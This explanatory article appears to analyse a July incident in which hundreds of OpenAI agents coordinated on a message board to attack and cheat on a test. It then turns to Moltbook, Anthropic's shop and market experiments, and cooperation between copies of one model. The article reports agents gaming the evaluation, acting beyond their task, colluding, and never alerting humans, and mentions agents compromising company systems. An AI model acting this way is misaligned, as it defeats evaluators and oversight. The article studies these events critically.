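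The attack grew out of an effort to cheat on a test. Hundreds of agents coordinated on it for days. Most joined to find out how the test was graded, because they believed a grader would fail any agent that had reached its answer improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check.

The agents divided the work. The one that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, so it could work for longer before it had to stop. While active, this successor issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often handed parts on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Other coordinators took over during the attack itself, when many agents specialised in one part of it.

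The group also developed rules that let an agent claim a shared resource, ask others to wait, or veto a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate checked how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. Two agents also separately invented personal mailboxes. The second came into common use, though nobody ever wrote to the first.

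Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, but agents still volunteered or let others persuade them. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, so those who agreed often had little to lose. One agent agreed despite having a very large budget left, because it reasoned that its prospects were already close to zero. Another tried to postpone its experiment for two hours but gave in when a peer reminded it of its promise. A third withdrew because it decided that the benefit to the group did not justify the risk to its task.

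Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several results that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. They qualify this in a footnote, noting that the group never achieved its main goal and that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. Their claim about a single agent is strongest for the self-sacrificing experiments, because an agent whose run has ended cannot use what it discovered.

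Coordination also broke down. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to wait, and at least one found that somebody had changed work it was about to run. Another mistakenly posted under a peer's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages to prove who had written them, but at least one appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

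Agents often noted that the attack went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

### What the investigators could not examine

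OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which formally covered events from 26 June onward, though nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators spent six days on site and could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text.

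How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. This matters for generalising from the incident, because one researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that training explains the mutual help, the incident is better evidence of one company's methods than of what capable agents tend to do.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the participants. In The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk described their analysis as "very credulous", because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them. The report warns that the analysis may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The investigators checked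 what they could by hand and noticed no deliberate lies, but could not rule them out.

Another problem is that OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the message board, so they contain a great deal about agents that joined it and almost nothing about the majority that never did. Comparing the two groups might show whether an impossible task, a large budget or luck led agents to the board.

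The number of participants also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The agents in the attack read the same messages and mostly ran on the same model. If the correlation between their decisions were 0.5, the correction that survey statisticians use would reduce 700 agents to about two independent observations.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told reporters the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part, because agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aviation systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent, The Indian Express reports. The company's own account covers the full two months, but in less depth than the inquiry.

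Similar complaints returned in November, when OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could limit what the assessors saw and, in many cases, choose which staff they spoke to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

METR had proposed a more ambitious kind of inquiry in the summer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents might have done something worse. They would then try to trace the behaviour to its causes in training. The July inquiry covered much of the first part but did not look for causes in training.

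Outside experts would also be able to run the models involved, which would give them some of the control that observation lacks. They could restart an agent from just before it found the message board, give it a solvable task, and see whether it still joined.

A collection of incidents is not enough to show how common they are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. That would be about one in 23,000 runs if the cases came from a million runs, or one in 23 million if they came from a billion. Companies would have to publish the number of runs, and how thoroughly they searched them, before anyone could estimate the rate.

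### Which proxies pointed to this behaviour

Any comparison between the July incident and earlier proxy studies is an interpretation, because it is made after the event. There are so many proxies that some would have matched whatever the agents did.

The naming game seems to have been a good guide to the July agents' behaviour, because they adopted message formats and mailboxes much as the game's populations had settled on shared names. The consensus experiments also suggested that large groups of capable models can follow a majority, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already on the board quickly joined the attack. Conformity may explain this, but the agents also had a practical reason to join.

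Unlike the firms in the lysine cartel, the July group had no informer. Investigators could read the group's messages, but there were so many that they needed another AI system to go through them.

Results from public goods games gave reason to expect free riding. Reasoning models often kept their tokens in the 2025 studies, and cooperation collapsed in Willis and colleagues' simulation of large groups. The July agents also reasoned at length before acting, yet Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding. One likely reason is that an agent that shares a discovery still has it, unlike a token it gives away. On a public board, everyone can use the discovery, however large the group. This explains why agents freely exchanged tips better than it explains why they ran experiments that sacrificed their own tasks.

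No one could have predicted the attack from small games, because the program that runs a game accepts only a fixed list of moves. The incident also complicates the idea that models behave better when they recognise a test, since these agents recognised that they were being tested and much of their misconduct was an attempt to pass.

### Moltbook and its human authors

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. These agents had thousands of owners, whereas the July agents all worked for one company. Posts on the site included the founding of a religion called Crustafarianism, declarations that humanity was obsolete, and discussions of whether the posts' authors were conscious. News media around the world described Moltbook as a society of machines.

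People were more involved than it seemed. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed to have. A flaw also let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. The software behind the agents woke them at intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while prompting by a person makes the timing less regular.

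For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give a ratio above 1.

| Ratio | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Influenced by a person | 54.8% |

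The table covers only the 9,838 accounts, out of almost 56,000, that had at least five posts. Li also looked for the first posts on six viral topics, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, and traced none of them to a clearly autonomous account.

Irregular timing is an uncertain sign of human control, because an agent may also post irregularly when its server fails or when little on the site prompts it to post. The timing labels had no significant association with two other possible signs, promotional content and the profiles of the agents' owners. Li therefore relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But Li reports the result inconsistently, writing in one passage that human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that the automatic ones did. This makes the 15 per cent figure uncertain. It is safer to conclude that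 the site's most famous posts are not evidence of what agents do on their own.

An agent that posts on a schedule still partly follows instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The site's own instructions also made suggestions. They included the phrase "my human", which was common in early posts and which many readers found touching or sinister.

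The platform had a huge number of agents, but they interacted surprisingly little. About 94 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human networks. Four accounts wrote almost a third of all comments, nearly all of them on a single day.

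Other studies of Moltbook face the same difficulty. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that the accounts it studied were non-human, and calls the lack of a comparable human forum its most important gap. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) recommends combining data from the site with controlled simulations that vary the prompts, models, memory and rules of interaction.

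### Shops and markets with real money

Some companies have let agents handle real money in a setting small enough to follow closely. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers, set prices and chatted with customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs restocked the shelves. One employee made a request that a designer of simulated customers might not have thought of, asking for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then wanted one too, and the agent sold the cubes below cost. Customers also talked it into discounts, and it lost money overall.

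Anthropic later gave the shop newer models and added a second agent as its chief executive. Business improved, but the executive approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. Both agents ran on Claude, so the executive probably shared the leniency it was meant to correct.

Project Deal, also by Anthropic, came closer to a market of agents with different principals. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. The company also ran versions in which some people had a stronger model than others. The stronger model got better deals on average, but people with the weaker one did not seem to notice their disadvantage. If this also happens in larger markets, people may not replace an agent that keeps getting worse deals, and complaints will be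 a poor measure of harm.

The participants in Project Deal were colleagues trading things worth about $20 on average, and every agent was a version of Claude. In late 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models from different developers $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. Two made a profit and four lost money. $10,000 was far too little to move the market, so the models barely affected one another. In all these experiments, the money belonged to people, and an agent that lost it faced no consequences unless its owner reacted.

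### Copies of one model with one owner

The July incident remains the best record of a large group of agents pursuing a difficult goal, but agents with rival owners would have had different incentives. In the test, one agent's success did not reduce the others' chances. If only the first hundred to finish could have passed, an agent would have reduced its own chances by sharing any discovery.

Copies of one model may also cooperate more easily. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that GPT-4 played, an agent that expects its partner to make the same choice with probability *q* can expect an average of 8*q* points from cooperating and 5*q* + 10(1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when *q* is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. The choices of two copies with the same instructions could well match that often, while those of models from different developers might not. Some decision theorists reject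 this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, but copies may make the same choice whether or not they reason this way.

Ownership adds to the difference. A company benefits when its agents help one another, so it has a reason to train them to do so. It has no such reason to make them help a competitor's agents, and it has strong reasons to train them to keep secrets and refuse assignments from strangers. Agents with rival owners might therefore collude less than the July group did, but they would also have more reasons for conflict. The incident contains almost no evidence about how agents bargain, threaten or break contracts on behalf of people with opposed interests.

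Rival owners may still use the same model. If two competing shops both ran their purchasing agents on Claude, the agents would have different goals but many of the same habits, and they might recognise each other's way of working as quickly as the July agents did. In that case, some of the evidence would still apply despite the rivalry.

Common ownership also made it easier to respond to the attack. OpenAI deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. If the agents had run on several models and belonged to fifty companies, no single company could have done the same.
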